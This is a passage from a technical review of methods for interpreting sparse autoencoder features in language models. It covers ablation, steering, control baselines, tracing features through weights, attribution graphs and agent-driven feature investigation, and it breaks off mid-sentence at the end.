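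In one experiment, researchers asked Claude 3 Sonnet for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball and measured each feature's effect on the logit of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany". The five features with the largest ablation effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. Ranking features by activation would have missed most of these, since the Lakers feature ranked 70th and the California feature 97th. When the researchers asked instead for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Bryant and Lakers features still had large effects, but the California and Los Angeles features had little effect.

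The team calls the example somewhat cherry-picked. With other comparison tokens, ablation sometimes picked out features for trivia questions or for places in general. These features may lead the model to answer with some city, whichever one it is. Reports of ablation results should therefore always state which tokens were compared.

### When other features hide the effect

A small change in loss does not prove that a feature is unimportant. Suppose two features each add 5 to the correct token's logit, and the only competing token has a logit of 0.

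| Features present | Logit of the correct token | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 |
| One | 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 |
| Neither | 0 | 50% | 0.69 |

Removing either feature alone barely changes the loss, although the two together account for the full effect on it. Each feature's contribution is visible in the logit here, so the logit is worth recording along with the loss. Logits can also fail to show an effect if later layers compensate for the removed feature.

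Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features for single tokens, where the expected effect is easy to define. They chose features whose decoder directions closely matched one token's embedding, the vector a model first uses to represent that token. They ablated each feature wherever it fired and measured the change in the token's logit. As controls, they used other features from the same autoencoder with similar average activations. They ran 208 tests, one for each layer in seven pairings of a model with a set of autoencoders. In 178 of the tests, ablating the chosen features lowered the logit significantly more than ablating the controls did.

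Most of these effects are small. The average drop in the logit was 0.52 for features for numbers and digits, but only 0.06 for features for content nouns, which made up about half the total. A drop of 0.06 reduces a token's odds by about 6%, so "causally necessary" overstates the effect. The measure may also miss a feature's main effect. For a feature that fires on the word it represents, the logit at that position reflects how likely the model is to repeat the word. A feature for "Golden" might therefore score poorly even if it is essential for predicting "Gate".

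Part of the effect may also be arithmetic, because GPT-2 and the Gemma models use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Removing a vector that resembles a token's embedding therefore directly lowers that token's logit. Cho and colleagues checked this by comparing their features with others that were equally close to an embedding. The difference remained significant in eight of nine cases.

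Cho and colleagues also looked for masking by applying the unembedding matrix to the edited layer and finding the token's new rank. In Llama Scope, a collection of autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, about 98% of tokens stayed within twice their previous rank. For Gemma Scope on the two Gemma 2 models, the figure was 62 to 71%. They conclude that other Llama Scope features carry much the same information. The part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct could also carry it, since ablation leaves that part in place. The difference between the two collections could also come from the models rather than the autoencoders, because Llama Scope was run only on Llama 3.1 and a DeepSeek model derived from it. A comparison of two families of autoencoders on the same Gemma models gives better evidence that the choice of autoencoder matters. For 627 matched tokens, removing one family's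 feature disturbed later layers more than removing the other's. An ablation result for a feature in one autoencoder may therefore not hold for a similar feature in another.

The effect of removing a feature also depends on its layer. In Gemma 2 2B, removing features from the last quarter of the layers changed the token's logit 13 to 30 times as much as removing features from the first quarter. In Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B, removing early features disrupted subsequent layers 4 to 16 times as much as removing late ones. An investigator studying an early feature should therefore measure more than the logit of a single token.

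Removing several related features together can reveal an effect that is hidden when they are removed one at a time. In one of Hoang and colleagues' tasks, the prompt assigns labels to pairs of trigger words, and the model must find one of these pairs among unrelated words and give its label. Removing nine features that were active on nearly all such prompts cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4% on questions that Gemma 2 2B had answered correctly. Removing nine other features with similar firing rates and strengths left accuracy at an average of 93.6% over 20 trials. This shows that the group matters, but not that each feature in it does.

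### Steering

Steering sets the feature's activation to a chosen value *s*:

x′ = x + (s − f(x))d

Bricken and colleagues gave their one-layer model the numbers from 1 to 10, set the Arabic feature to its highest observed activation, and let the model continue the text. The generated text fitted their interpretation of the feature. When Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times its maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge. When they set the transit infrastructure feature to 5 times its maximum, the model mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have.

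The bridge result is good evidence about what the direction represents, since a badly chosen direction would be unlikely to make a model talk about that one bridge. But it is weak evidence about what the feature does in normal use, because the feature never reaches such a high value without intervention. Suppose that the feature's contribution at its maximum is a quarter as long as the rest of the residual stream and at right angles to it. At 10 times the maximum, the contribution is 2.5 times as long as the rest. Normalisation then shrinks the rest of the stream to 37% of its usual size, so the model also loses much of its information about the prompt.

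A large push along one feature's direction also moves the residual stream along similar directions. If another feature's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the bridge feature's, a push of ten times the bridge feature's maximum moves the stream along that other direction by three times the same maximum. The output may then partly reflect the other feature.

It is therefore best to start with values the feature takes on real text and increase them gradually. A slight increase in mentions of the bridge at a typical activation is better evidence of what the feature does in normal use than a dramatic change at 10 times the maximum. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that features can be better steering tools than simpler methods, but that is a separate question.

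### Controls

Almost any large enough change to a model's activations changes its output. Each of the following controls rules out a different explanation for the effect.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Random directions, with a push of the same size | Any push this large would do the same |
| Other features with the same firing rate and similar strength | Removing any feature this active would do the same |
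| A dose–response curve, with activations below and above the natural value | The effect appears only at extreme values, or any departure from the natural value does damage |
| Off-target effects on outputs unrelated to the concept | The edit damages the model in general |

Random directions are probably the easiest of these baselines to beat. Later layers respond to directions that carry information, and a random direction usually overlaps little with any of them. A matched feature is a harder comparison because the model may use it for something else.

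*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (August 2026) combined most of these controls and set its thresholds before running the tests. Its model estimates a neutrino's direction from flashes of light in Antarctic ice. The feature described earlier, whose removal had almost no effect, fires on "bright-clean" events, which have plenty of light and little noise.

Several further checks support this negative result. Replacing the whole activation vector with its average changed the estimated direction by 56.4 degrees, so the measurement could have detected a large effect. The researchers also steered at natural strength by copying activations from clean events into noisy ones, which also had no effect. To test for masking, they removed 194 features that all fired less on noisier events. This made no difference in three of four autoencoders trained from different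 random starting points. In the fourth, the estimate moved by about 10 degrees because the group included a feature essential for reconstructing the activations.

The team then trained a second output component on the same activations to predict how wrong the direction estimate would be. Removing the bright-clean feature raised this predicted error by a little over a third, far more than removing any of 20 matched controls. So whether the model uses a feature depends on which output the investigator measures. In a language model, a feature with no effect on answers to factual questions could still influence tone or refusals.

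Another feature fired more strongly, on average, on brighter events. The dose–response curve for the error in the direction is V-shaped, with its lowest point at the activation's natural value. The direction estimate therefore depends on the activation staying at that value, and there is no sign that a higher value gives the model useful information about brightness. Setting the activation to zero increased the error by 15.0 degrees on bright events and 10.9 on dim ones, which on its own would have suggested that the model uses brightness to find the direction. Unlike the error in the direction, the predicted error changed monotonically as the activation rose.

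### Features that match a concept but never fire

An autoencoder can have a decoder direction that matches a concept almost exactly and still never use it for that concept. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, demonstrated this in a small artificial model whose true features are known. The model had to store 32 features in 8 dimensions and kept 22 of them. Bal matched each of the 22 to the closest decoder direction, ablated that autoencoder feature and compared the intended effect with the off-target effects:

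ablation specificity = fall in the target output / average change in the other outputs

A ratio near 1 means the edit affects everything about equally. In a well-trained autoencoder, the median ratio was 134. But two of the 22 matches had a ratio of zero, even though their cosine similarities with the true features were above 0.999, because the matched feature never fired when the true one was present.

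This happened because the model had stored some features in pairs that point in opposite directions, as in the toy models of superposition. The autoencoder learned one decoder direction for each pair, and since activations cannot be negative, it fired for only one member. Forcing the activation to a negative value still produced the other member, with specificities of 310 and 203. A direction can therefore steer a model towards a concept that the feature never detects. This is a reason to be cautious about experiments that clamp a feature to a negative value, as Templeton and colleagues did with the code-error feature, because the effect may come from whatever lies in the opposite direction.

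The audit's headline figure, that up to 77% of matched features are inert, is misleading. It comes from a deliberately degraded autoencoder in which 17 of 22 matched features never fired. Bal describes the 77% as a share of the features that passed the usual test, a cosine of at least 0.90, but identifies only one of the 17 as passing it. In a more carefully controlled rerun, 3 of the 18 features that passed were inert.

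Bal also tested an autoencoder for GPT-2 small on 83 concepts, estimating each concept's direction from eight texts that contained it and eight that did not. Only seven concepts had a match, even with the threshold lowered to 0.5. One of the seven matched features never fired, but seven is too few to estimate a rate. The median ablation specificity was 1.6, so a typical ablation affected the concept's own tokens only slightly more than other concepts' tokens. Checking how often a feature fires on texts that contain its concept takes very little computation and is worth doing before any ablation.

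### How effects vary with context

A feature can have a real effect that changes from one prompt to the next. Hoang and colleagues ablated each feature in up to 64 contexts, recorded the change in every logit, and checked whether the resulting vectors of changes pointed in the same direction. They compared value-like features, which carry stable information such as which country a city is in, with pointer-like features, which support an operation on whatever the prompt supplies, such as copying a word.

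| | Pointer-like, three autoencoders | Value-like, ReLU | Value-like, TopK | Value-like, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features with enough data | 239 | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |
| One consistent direction | 3 | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| Some low-dimensional structure | 3 (1%) | 1,078 (14%) | 424 (36%) | 530 (30%) |
| No clear structure | 233 (97%) | 6,620 (86%) | 718 (62%) | 1,211 (69%) |

The pointer-like result makes sense because a feature that helps the model copy a word should make "apple" more likely in one prompt and "car" in another. We therefore shouldn't expect its effects to share a direction. An investigator who expects every feature to promote a fixed set of tokens would wrongly dismiss this one.

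The value-like result is more surprising, but partly reflects how the team chose and measured the features. An automatic search for features that help change a city's country selected 12,900 of the ReLU autoencoder's 65,536 features. It is unlikely that a fifth of the autoencoder's features are about countries. The comparison also covers the whole vocabulary, about 256,000 tokens in Gemma 2. If ablation always lowered "France" by 3 logits and also shifted every other token by a random amount of about 0.02, the random shifts would add up to a vector about 10 logits long. The cosine between two such effects would then be only about 0.08, even though the effect on "France" never varied. A case study should therefore report how consistent the effect is both on the tokens named in the hypothesis and on the whole vocabulary. All these results come from one layer of one model.

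### Describing and choosing features by their effects

Labels can also be based on a feature's effects. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) had a language model write labels from the tokens most closely associated with a feature's weights. They compared token lists made from the encoder weights or the decoder direction, using either the embedding or the unembedding matrix, and chose the decoder direction with the unembedding matrix, the same combination as in logit weights. They judged these variants by how well the labels described the text that activates the feature, so the comparison favours features that fire on and promote the same thing. For the apostrophe feature described earlier, which helps predict "s", a label based on promoted tokens would describe the output and miss the apostrophe. Writing separate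 descriptions of what activates the feature and what it promotes avoids this problem.

The distinction between what activates a feature and what the feature does to the output also matters when choosing features for steering. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each feature two scores based on the tokens with its highest logit weights. The input score measures how well those tokens match the text that activates the feature, and the output score measures how well they match the feature's effect on what the model writes. Features with high output scores steered the model much better, while those with high input scores steered it poorly even when they seemed relevant to the concept. The experiments covered only single features from the residual streams of Gemma 2 models.

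Later work suggests that the output score may not be the best guide. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), choosing features by how much they changed the model's confidence in its next token gave better steering in all three models tested. *From Input to Output* (2026) chose features in Gemma 2 2B using descriptions of both the text that activates them and their effects. Its overall steering result was 30.5% better than with the output score and 23.2% better than with no selection. These figures imply that selecting by the output score was about 6% worse than not selecting. A high output score is therefore a reason to try steering with a feature, but the investigator still has to run the experiment.

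## Tracing how earlier parts of the model compute the feature

Activating examples, constructed inputs and steering only show how a feature behaves on inputs that someone chose to run. Its response to any other input depends on the model's weights, so tracing the feature back through them can predict triggers that don't appear in any dataset example, such as the Hindi character that activates the bracket-and-quotation-mark feature from the 2024 case studies. Tracing can also show which earlier word activated a feature, and distinguish features that activate on the same text for different reasons.

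### Splitting an activation into contributions

Feature attribution divides a feature's activation among the earlier components that produced it. The calculation starts with the pre-activation, which is the encoder's weighted sum before the ReLU step. For a feature of the residual stream, this is a dot product plus a constant:

pre-activation = w · r + constant

Here *w* stands for the feature's encoder weights and *r* for the residual stream. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so *r* is itself a sum:

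r = token embedding + outputs of earlier attention heads + outputs of earlier MLP layers

Some models also add a vector for the token's position. The dot product of *w* with a sum equals the sum of the dot products of *w* with each part, so each component contributes separately.

Suppose *w* is (1, 2) and the constant is −3. The token's embedding is (2, 1), and two attention heads add (0, 1.5) and (1, −0.5). The dot products of these three vectors with *w* are 4, 3 and 0, and adding the constant to their sum gives a pre-activation of 4. Without the first head, the activation would fall to 1. Without the second, it would stay at 4, even though that head's output isn't zero.

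This split is exact, but it goes back only one step. If an earlier MLP layer contributes 3, we still don't know what made the layer produce that output.

### Working back through an MLP layer

The features in the 2024 case studies came from autoencoders trained on MLP layers, so the researchers had to get through an MLP layer before they could split anything. An MLP layer is not linear, and most features depend on a large number of its neurons. The researchers therefore approximated the layer by its gradient on one example, a step called linearisation:

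n = gradient of w · MLP(r) with respect to r

The result, *n*, is a direction in the residual stream just before the MLP layer. It replaces *w* in the sum above.

The approximation works only near the example used to compute it. Suppose a feature depends on a single neuron, and its pre-activation is 3 × ReLU(u), where *u* is the neuron's input. At u = 2, the pre-activation is 6 and the gradient is 3, so linearisation correctly predicts that lowering *u* by 1 will lower the pre-activation by 3. It also predicts that lowering *u* by 3 will lower the pre-activation by 9, but the true drop is 6, because the neuron's output cannot go below zero. At u = −1 the gradient is zero, so linearisation attributes nothing to any component, even though raising *u* by 3 would switch the neuron on. It is therefore best to compute the gradient where the feature fires strongly.

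Multiplying *n* by different parts of the model's weights then suggests what activates the feature.

| To find | Calculate | What the result leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens that activate the feature directly | *n* · (each token's embedding) | The effect of other tokens in the text |
| Tokens that activate it through an attention head | (Vᵀn) · (each token's embedding), where V is the matrix the head applies to whatever it attends to | Whether the head attends to the token |
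| Earlier features that activate it | *n* · (each earlier feature's decoder direction) | Whether the earlier feature is active |

The first calculation, a token read-off, scores every token in the vocabulary at once. The second and third calculations leave out values that depend on the prompt. For a particular prompt, the investigator can include these values by multiplying by how much the head attends to each token or by the earlier feature's activation.

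The model also normalises the residual stream before each MLP layer. An investigator can freeze this step, treating the scaling factor as a constant, or include it in the gradient. Including it can remove useful information, because normalisation cancels any change in the stream's overall length and the gradient therefore loses the part of *n* that points along the stream. In a small model, one token can account for much of the stream, so the lost part may be what the investigator is looking for. The researchers recommend freezing where possible, but for one of their features, attribution stopped matching ablation altogether when they froze normalisation. It is safer to try both and compare the results with an intervention.

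### Five reverse-engineered features

Four of the five features came from the one-layer model and the last from the two-layer model. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features.

For the feature that fires on the token (', the researchers scored all 48,262 tokens in the vocabulary. The top token was (' itself, but ह was also among the highest. When they ran the model on text containing ह, the feature fired, though less strongly than on ('. Why it fires on ह is still unknown. The researchers suspected that the two tokens had similar embeddings, but other tokens had embeddings closer to that of (' and did not activate the feature.

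The same feature also shows how a read-off can mislead. Two attention heads seemed to signal to the feature that the text was code, one through tokens that open lists and the other through closing brackets. But the second head's top token was "Illustration", and adding it to prompts had no apparent effect. A lone quotation mark scored highly for the first head but contributed little in practice, because the head attended mostly to another token.

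Another feature fires on "is" in "it is", especially after punctuation. The read-off for one head consisted of fragments such as "stitial" and "undes". They looked like noise and no one would have tried them, but they had a small real effect. "Then it is" produced an activation of 1.39, "stitial it is" 1.52 and "undes it is" 1.63. A comma in the same place produced 1.73. The read-off missed a more ordinary trigger, the full stop, which also raises the activation slightly but ranked only 9,097th.

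A third feature fires on "is" in religious and political text. Its direct read-off contained forms of the verb "to be". One attention head supplied the context, with top tokens such as "mythology", "soul" and "Divine". This suggests a general way for a model to build a feature for a word in a particular context. The current token supplies the word, and a few heads attend to related words earlier in the text.

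The feature for 't, the ending of words like "don't", produced the clearest conflict between methods. On one example, attribution gave a total contribution of only 0.34 from attention to all tokens except the start-of-text marker, which suggested that attention hardly mattered. But when the researchers replaced the attention layer's output with its output from a prompt on which the feature did not fire, the feature's activation changed by 1.12.

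Linearisation is a likely cause, since it ignores how the MLP layer combines attention's output with everything else. But the two numbers also measure slightly different things. The first excludes the starting marker, while the second comes from replacing attention's whole output, which also brings in whatever the other prompt's attention contributed. Repeating the replacement with several other prompts, including some on which the feature fires, would show how much of the 1.12 depends on the choice of prompt.

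The feature in the two-layer model was harder to trace. It fires on the quotation mark that opens a value in a Python dictionary, as in {'name': '. The direct read-off from the second MLP layer was mostly unintelligible, and the expected quotation mark ranked 159th. One attention head in the first layer made sense because it picked up the colon just before the quotation mark.

The researchers had hoped to express this feature in terms of a few first-layer features, but 512 first-layer features had weights more than two standard deviations from the mean. If the weights were normally distributed, about 370 of the 16,384 features would be that far out on one side, or 750 on both, so the count shows little more than that no small group stood out. The first-layer feature with the largest weight fired on much the same text, but was often strong where the later feature was weak. Most of the 512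 would be inactive on any given prompt, so the number that matter for that prompt should be much smaller.

### Checking linearisation with patching

The researchers compared gradients across examples to find out how far to trust them. For the Python dictionary feature, they used 48 examples covering its whole range of pre-activations. The gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.70 among the 24 highest examples, 0.31 among the 24 lowest, and 0.11 between the two groups. A gradient from a strong example therefore describes other strong examples fairly well, but is little help in explaining why the feature stays inactive elsewhere. Averaging the gradients of many strong examples gives a steadier direction, and raised the expected quotation mark from 159th to 87th place.

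Path patching is a more direct check, which changes one component's input and leaves everything else as it was. The researchers gave the second MLP layer the embedding of "corro", one of the unintelligible top tokens, in place of the quotation mark's, while the rest of the model still received the quotation mark. The activation rose, which confirmed the read-off, but only by 0.11, compared with 4.5 on a typical trigger. With "VERY", another top token, a small step towards its embedding raised the activation but larger steps lowered it, because the gradient was accurate only near the quotation mark's embedding.

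Patching every token in the vocabulary would take tens of thousands of runs, so it is sensible to rank the tokens by gradient and patch only the top ones. This misses triggers with a low gradient rank, such as the full stop, so inputs from the feature's activating examples should be patched too.

### The "board" feature

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided the MLP problem by training autoencoders on the outputs of attention layers. They placed the outputs of a layer's heads side by side in one long vector, so that each stretch of a feature's encoder weights belongs to one head. The pre-activation then splits exactly:

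pre-activation = w₁ · z₁ + w₂ · z₂ + … + constant

Here *z₁* is the first head's output and *w₁* is the matching part of the encoder. Each head's output is a weighted average over earlier tokens, so with the attention weights held fixed, its contribution can also be split by source token.

One feature in the same two-layer model as the Python dictionary feature supports induction, in which a model predicts that a repeated token will be followed by the same token as before. If a text contains "blackboard" and later "black", the feature fires on the second "black" and promotes "board" more than any other token.

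The evidence for how earlier parts of the model compute this feature is unusually clear. Over 10 million tokens, head 1.6 (head 6 in the second layer, counting from zero) accounted for 94% of the variance in the feature's pre-activation. Most of the variance came from attention to earlier "board" tokens, and that share exceeded 99.9% when the activation was above 5. In the ablation, 82% of the total increase in loss came from cases where "board" was the correct next token, which fits this account.

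The team also tested whether the feature responded to induction in general, or fired whenever the model predicted "board". In a repeating random sequence of tokens, it fired only where "board" was due, not throughout the sequence as it should if it responded to induction in general. It did not fire after "ran her fingernails on a chalk", where the model should predict "board", but it did fire when "chalkboard" had appeared earlier in the sentence. In a million tokens, the feature did not fire in 68 cases that fitted the induction pattern. The team read all of them and concluded that "board" was not a sensible prediction there, often because the text gave stronger grounds for repeating another token.

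The trace also led to similar features. The researchers found 586 features whose decoder directions came mainly from head 1.6, and tested whether each fired before repetitions of the token it promoted most but not before that token's first occurrence. This was true of 450 of them, compared with 3 of 500 features to which that head contributed little.

Few features depend so heavily on one head. A feature in the same model for questions that begin with "Which" drew on three heads that each explained more than 10% of the variance. When the contributions were split by source token instead, "Which" tokens explained over half of the variance, and over 95% when the feature's activation was above 2. If no head dominates, an investigator should add up the contributions from each source token across all heads before concluding that the feature has no simple cause.

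Source tokens can also suggest an interpretation that the activating tokens don't. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) studied a feature in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B whose activating tokens had no clear pattern. The tokens that contributed most through attention heads included "the", "this", "former" and earlier mentions of the same thing, which suggested that the feature fires on references to something already known. They also grouped each feature's activating passages by which earlier components contributed. Features in layer 7 had 4.5 groups on average, so one mechanism may explain only part of when a feature fires. However, the number of groups depends on the clustering settings, and a feature with several groups can still have one meaning.

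### Why a head attends where it does

Splitting the "board" feature by source token shows that head 1.6 copied information from "board". It doesn't show why the head attended there, because the calculation takes the attention weights as given. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) also tried to explain the attention weights. They trained autoencoders on single attention heads in GPT-2 small and calculated two scores from the weights. An attention score measures how strongly a feature on the current token draws attention to a feature on an earlier one. A value score measures how much the earlier feature raises or lowers the feature under study.

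If both scores are high, they form what the paper calls a skip-gram rule. For example, one feature fires on "then" when "If" appears anywhere earlier in the text.

An absence rule arises when another token attracts attention but has a negative value score. For example, one feature fires at the end of web addresses, where "com" follows "://", but "twitter" in the text suppresses it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "://" has a value score of 2 and "twitter" has −1. If all the attention goes to "://", the contribution is 2. If three quarters of it goes to "twitter" instead, the contribution is 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.25, and the feature does not fire. A list of activating examples would not reveal this rule, because "twitter" is missing from all of them.

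To test such rules in the first layer, the team took text that matched a skip-gram rule and added one to four copies of a suppressing token before it. The average activation fell as they added more copies. It is less certain how common these rules are, since the paper's figures range from more than a quarter of features to a majority. The team also found a few counting rules, including one for a feature that tends to fire more strongly when "games" has appeared several times.

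Around 100 skip-gram rules described most features well, but the test was easy because the rules only had to separate a feature's 100 strongest activations from 100 texts on which it was inactive. Weak activations were left out. The fit was also worse in later layers. A list of 100 rules is more useful for predicting a feature's activations than for understanding the feature, unless the investigator can see what the rules have in common.

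### Attribution graphs

For a feature deep in a large model, tracing back one step at a time becomes unmanageable, and the errors from repeated linearisation add up. To make tracing easier, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) replaced the model's MLP layers with cross-layer transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it uses an MLP layer's input to predict the layer's output instead of reconstructing that input. In the cross-layer version, each feature can contribute to the outputs of its own layer and all later MLP layers.

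Once features stand in for the MLP layers, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

contribution of feature s to feature t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

The weight between two features is the sum over every path from the first feature's decoder directions to the second feature's encoder, including paths through attention heads. An attribution graph has a node for each active feature and an arrow for each contribution, and the contributions into a feature add up to its pre-activation. Pruning then removes most of the nodes, keeping those with the most influence on the output. A feature from an ordinary autoencoder on the residual stream can also be the endpoint of a trace, because its pre-activation is also a dot product with the stream.

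When run on its own, the largest replacement for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. The graphs therefore use a local replacement model, built for one prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that this version freezes the original's attention patterns and normalisation, and adds a correction for the error in each layer. These changes guarantee that its activations match the original's exactly on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

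| What the local replacement model assumes | What the graph leaves out |
|---|---|
| Attention patterns are fixed | Why a head attended to a token, and how features redirect attention |
| Normalisation is fixed | How a change in one component rescales the others |
| A correction covers whatever the transcoder fails to reconstruct | What produced the corrected part |
| Only active features matter | Features that matter because something suppressed them |
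| Transcoder features do the same work as the MLP layers | Any difference between their mechanisms |

The first assumption would hide much of how the model computes the "board" feature. Ameisen and colleagues give a similar example, in which a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt". The graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but omits that the model attended to that token because "Aunt" came before it. Friedman and colleagues cite a concurrent method that adds this step by splitting attention scores into contributions from pairs of features.

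The last assumption is the most important one to test. When the team ablated one feature and measured the effect on another, the graph's estimates of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. They also made the same changes to the original model and the local replacement model. The effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Short traces are therefore more trustworthy than long ones, and an investigator should test each important arrow by changing the earlier feature in the original model.

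*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026) examined 13 open transcoders and found that many features closely copy a single neuron. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these features made up between 58% and 83% of all feature activations. They responded to small changes in the input much as the real MLP layer did, while the other features generally did not. The other features could still pick out specific two-word phrases that no neuron isolated. A feature can therefore detect something well even if it is a poor guide to how the model detects it. Before relying on a step in a graph, it is worth checking whether the transcoder feature matches a neuron, and testing it more thoroughly if it doesn't.

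Graphs have nevertheless helped researchers correct mistaken interpretations. When the Anthropic team studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 + 59, they initially thought, based on dataset examples, that one feature represented any sum ending in 5. It represents only the addition of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. The weights distinguish the two interpretations, because the features that make the model write a number ending in 5 receive input from this "6 + 9" feature and also from a "7 + 8" feature.

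There is a mathematical reason for the intermediate step. If each number makes its own separate contribution to a feature's pre-activation, then

pre(1 + 4) + pre(2 + 3) = pre(1 + 3) + pre(2 + 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. A feature for "the sum is 5" must fire on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, which makes the left side positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive, so the feature would also fire on a sum of 4 or 6. The model needs intermediate features for particular pairs before it can represent the sum. An upstream account can thus rule out an interpretation that fits every example so far, if the model could not have computed such a feature at that point.

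These methods no longer require access to a company's own models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for making graphs of open models, with an interface on Neuronpedia, and *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) reports tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Training a cross-layer transcoder takes the most computation, but *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes training one for Llama 3.2 1B, with 65,536 features per layer, in 17 hours on a single machine with eight H100 processors.

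### Accounts from weights alone

An attribution graph explains one prompt. The weights between features are the same for every prompt, so in principle they could give a general account. The difficulty is that millions of features share the residual stream, and many pairs have large weights only because their directions happen to overlap. Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest weights of a feature that makes a model name a game, and many of the connected features had no clear link with games. They then multiplied each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features fire together:

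adjusted weight = weight × (average of aₛ × aₜ) / (average of aₜ)

Here *aₛ* and *aₜ* are the activations of the earlier and later features. The adjusted list made much more sense. But if two features never fire together in the dataset, their adjusted weight is zero, however large the original weight. The adjustment therefore discards triggers not seen in the dataset, which were the reason to read the weights, and any feature that keeps another one silent. An investigator looking for unexpected connections should also test the largest unadjusted weights.

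Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used no dataset. They multiplied each feature's encoder weights by the token embeddings to find the tokens it responds to, and calculated logit weights from its decoder direction to find the tokens it promotes. They counted a feature as semantic if its top tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and the scores were concentrated on a few tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, the encoder test identified many semantic features in the first layers and almost none after the first third of the model. The share identified by the decoder test rose with depth, to over half of the features in the last layer.

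The decline with depth is expected, because multiplying the encoder directly by the embeddings skips every layer in between. By the middle of a model, the residual stream contains much more than the original token, so a meaningless result for a feature in a deep layer is not evidence that the feature is meaningless.

The two read-offs give similar tokens in Gemma 2 because its embedding and unembedding share a matrix and its autoencoders' encoder and decoder directions are closely aligned. A late feature that seems to respond to "cold" in the input may therefore be helping the model output "cold". Ablation can't settle which it does, as Liu and Deng acknowledge, because it removes the feature's output without testing what activates the feature. In their experiments, ablating a semantic feature changed the logit of its associated token more than ablating a matched control did in 88 to 100%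 of pairs, but this supports only the decoder read-off.

Liu and Deng also found features that seem mainly to direct attention in the next layer. Removing these features changed that attention far more than removing matched controls did. A graph with fixed attention patterns would not show this role.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues built a simple test of the encoder read-off into their method, WeightLens. The method collects tokens with unusually high scores, adds those associated with strongly connected earlier features, then runs each token through the model and keeps only those that activate the feature. This produced descriptions for 59% of GPT-2's transcoder features, 33% of Gemma 2 2B's and 25% of Llama 3.2 1B's. Most of the other features probably depend on context, so no list of single tokens could describe them.

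### When the evidence disagrees

A prediction from the weights may still be partly right if the feature does not fire on the predicted trigger. The investigator can check whether the pre-activation rose without reaching the threshold and whether the relevant head attended to the token. In the Python dictionary case, the token Î had the highest score for the important head, but placing it before a quotation mark did not activate the feature at all. The third-ranked token, ))**(, produced an activation of 1.04, less than a quarter of the normal value. A predicted trigger that fails in several contexts is probably an artefact of linearisation and does not belong in the interpretation.

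If the unexpected trigger does activate the feature, the interpretation has to change, even if no dataset example contains the trigger. How much it changes depends on how common the trigger is and how strongly it activates the feature. "Fires on (', and more weakly on ह" is an accurate description. Calling the firing on ह an error would require evidence that the model doesn't use the feature there, which ablating the feature on Hindi text could provide. Interference between features could also cause such stray firing.

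When attribution and patching disagree about a component's importance, patching is more reliable for that prompt because it runs the real model. But its result depends on how the original input differs from its replacement, so a small effect may mean only that the two were similar. It is better to try several replacements, and the write-up should specify them.

What activates a feature may differ from what it promotes without the two conflicting, as the apostrophe feature showed. Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe a feature in layer 21 of Gemma 2 2B that fires on "on" and on certain verbs. It mainly makes the model write phrases such as "the basis of" or "based on", sometimes several tokens later. The upstream trace can connect the activation to this effect by showing which earlier words, such as "conducted" or "identified", made the phrase likely. If the trace reveals no such connection,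 the write-up should treat the link as unresolved.

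## Having AI agents carry out the investigation

Testing a single feature in all these ways takes a researcher a lot of time, so several groups have given the work to AI agents, which are language models that can run experiments and use the results to choose the next one. An agent proposes a hypothesis, writes some texts that should activate the feature and others that should not, runs them through the model under study, and revises the hypothesis to fit the results. It repeats these steps until the hypothesis passes its tests or the budget runs out. One-shot labeling, by contrast, produces a single label from a fixed set of examples.

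*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. One feature was labeled "English negative contractions using 'n't'". It didn't fire when the agent tested "won't" and "don't", so the agent narrowed the description to the ending of "can't".

### Four versions of the loop

Near misses matter most in this loop, because random text seldom exposes a hypothesis that is too broad. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) therefore searched for negative sentences that closely resemble the concept, which exposed biases in existing methods. They also split each description into components, to allow for features with several meanings, and refined the descriptions through a branching search. Ma, Liang and colleagues took a similar approach when they used model-written counterexamples to test reasoning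 features.

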